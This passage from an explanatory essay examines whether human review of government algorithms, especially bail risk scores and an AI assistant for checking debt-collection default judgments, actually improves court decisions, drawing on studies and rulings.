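Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection intended by any of these rules. The rules may therefore do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that nobody would trust by itself.

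Requiring human review can also shift the blame for an algorithm's errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use such a system.

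Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, by showing that the tool improves human decisions and that the proposed form of review works. The public would have to be able to review and approve that justification. The PSA would not have met this standard in Dane County, where a trial found no detectable improvement when judges received it. The tool tested in the Colorado trial might have met it, although the trial's main result was only just statistically significant.

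If an algorithm omits something relevant, Green thinks the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. But some relevant facts, such as a bus ticket in a defendant's pocket, are too unusual to build into a formula. And if a court drops the score, judges still have to decide who goes to jail. In New York, judges seem to have predicted missed court dates less accurately than a model of their own usual decisions, so removing a tool doesn't necessarily remove the errors that people worried about.

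Green's evidence predates several of the studies most relevant to his claim. Angelova and colleagues have since given stronger evidence that most judges made predictions worse when they overrode the algorithm. The Colorado trial is evidence against his claim, as is the performance of the Allegheny screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception.

The broader reply to Green is that review can be worth having even if it doesn't make predictions more accurate. One purpose is to correct wrong data. A formula can't detect that a clerk entered someone else's convictions in a defendant's file, but a person who hears the defendant's objection can check the original record. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include safeguards, among them the right to human intervention and the correction of inaccuracies. A reviewer who sees only the finished score can't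 correct the data behind it.

Review can also give the affected person a hearing. In Harris County, a defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. But human review doesn't guarantee a hearing. The Utah judges decided from a file, without hearing from anyone. A right to ask for review after the decision helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and as Green points out, the harm may already have happened.

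Some decisions depend on values as well as predictions. The Wisconsin court noted that sentencing serves to punish and deter, while COMPAS was designed to assess treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. Even with a perfectly accurate score, a judge would still have to decide how much punishment someone deserves. Green accepts that judges need to weigh such considerations, but doubts they can do so well after seeing a score, because experiments suggest that risk assessments make people give more weight to risk.

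Finally, a named judge can be made to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. Green's objection about blame shows the limits of this accountability. A judge can answer for how she treated one defendant, but other officials chose the county's tool and decided which scores would lead to a recommendation of detention, and they have to answer for those choices separately.

### When the system has read the file

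Point scores leave out most of what is in a defendant's file, so a reviewer has something to add. But a language model can read the affidavit, the charge description and the case notes. A model that read a full account of each offence could have told apart the two Harris County assault cases that the database recorded under the same charge. The model that researchers tested in Dane County received only the facts behind the PSA, so that comparison doesn't show what a model could do with the whole file.

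If courts used such systems, a judge's only private information would be what never reaches the file, such as a lawyer's answer to a question at the hearing. In cases decided without a hearing, she might have almost none.

She would have even less to add if she saw only the system's summary. The summary comes entirely from the file, so her decision can depend only on facts already in the file and on things unrelated to this defendant, such as her mood. By Alur and colleagues' standard, she adds no information to the file. She might still improve on the system's conclusion by reasoning better, for example by noticing that two dates in the summary conflict, but she can't restore a fact that the summary left out.

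Suppose a company buys an old credit card debt and sues in June 2024. The complaint dates the last payment to December 2020, but an attached statement shows that it was made in March 2019. Under a four-year time limit, the claim is in time if the complaint is right and more than a year late if the statement is right. If an AI system summarises only the complaint, a reviewer who relies on the summary will approve a claim that the court should reject. The reviewer can catch the mistake by opening the statement, even though the system had the same document.

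### Law students checking debt cases

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, only 6% of defendants respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

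Working with judges and attorneys from the court, the researchers built an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI language model. For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant pages and extracts quotations or tables. A separate step discards any that don't appear in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and briefly explains why, with links to the evidence.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and at most 10 minutes for each. Both groups could open the full files. The answer key came from a majority vote of three trained law student annotators, who didn't always agree, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

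Students with the assistant were right about 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for students without it, and took 26% less time per requirement. The table breaks down their errors, using counts calculated from the study's published rates. Each group made 1,428 decisions, including 89 where the requirement was not met.

| Who decides | Defects missed | Valid requirements rejected | Total errors |
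|---|---|---|---|
| Students without the assistant | 22 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with the assistant | 14 | 77 | 91 |
| Someone who approves everything | 89 | 0 | 89 |

Someone who approved every case unread would have been about as accurate as the students with the assistant, because defects are rare. But that person would have missed all the defects the review is meant to find. Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid requirements.

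The court may most need help catching defective cases. Worledge and colleagues randomly sampled 92 cases in which a plaintiff had requested a default judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests, although six of the cases had serious defects. Students without the assistant rejected cases much more readily than the court did, so the researchers think the assistant might help court staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch. They also note that experienced staff might use it differently and that shorter time limits could change the results.

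The assistant alone would have made about 106 errors, compared with 91 for the students who used it. The students did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it is an example of complementarity without private information, since the students and the assistant had the same files. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students working alone had judged correctly.

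The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much the citations helped. An earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe suggests that links to the original text matter. In 2024, Nielsen and co-authors gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or complaints with AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

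There is much less evidence about practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which four software lawyers saved substantial time with a specialised language model, but the researchers didn't measure how accuracy changed. None of these experiments tested judges deciding real cases.

### What doesn't carry over from scores to text

The Los Angeles students could check a recommendation against a page in the file. A bail judge can check the facts behind a 40% risk score, but not the score itself, because the outcome it predicts hasn't happened yet. The poor record of judges who overrode risk scores is therefore weak evidence that people can't catch mistakes they can check against a document. Similarly, the Los Angeles result gives little reason to expect that human reviewers would improve a language model's prediction of who will miss court.

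Selective labels are also less of a problem for document checks. Whether a bank statement shows a payment in March 2019 doesn't depend on what the court decided, so researchers can look for mistakes in every case. But much legal writing has no such answer to check against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review and note that the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently hard to measure. Without an agreed outcome, a court can't use the swapping test or calculate a misclassification rate to tell whether a judge improved a draft.

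A draft also contains many claims, and a reviewer can accept some and change others. Her first view and the system's therefore don't differ by a single amount, so the weight on advice has no obvious meaning. Replacing a draft takes more work than rejecting a score, so she may be more inclined to accept the draft. A form of double counting is still possible, because a judge who reads a summary and then the affidavit behind it may feel that two sources agree, although both contain the same officer's account.

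A court could test the people who review AI-drafted text by inserting known errors into some drafts, recording which ones they find, and correcting the rest before a judge signs anything. The same test would be unacceptable with risk scores in real cases.
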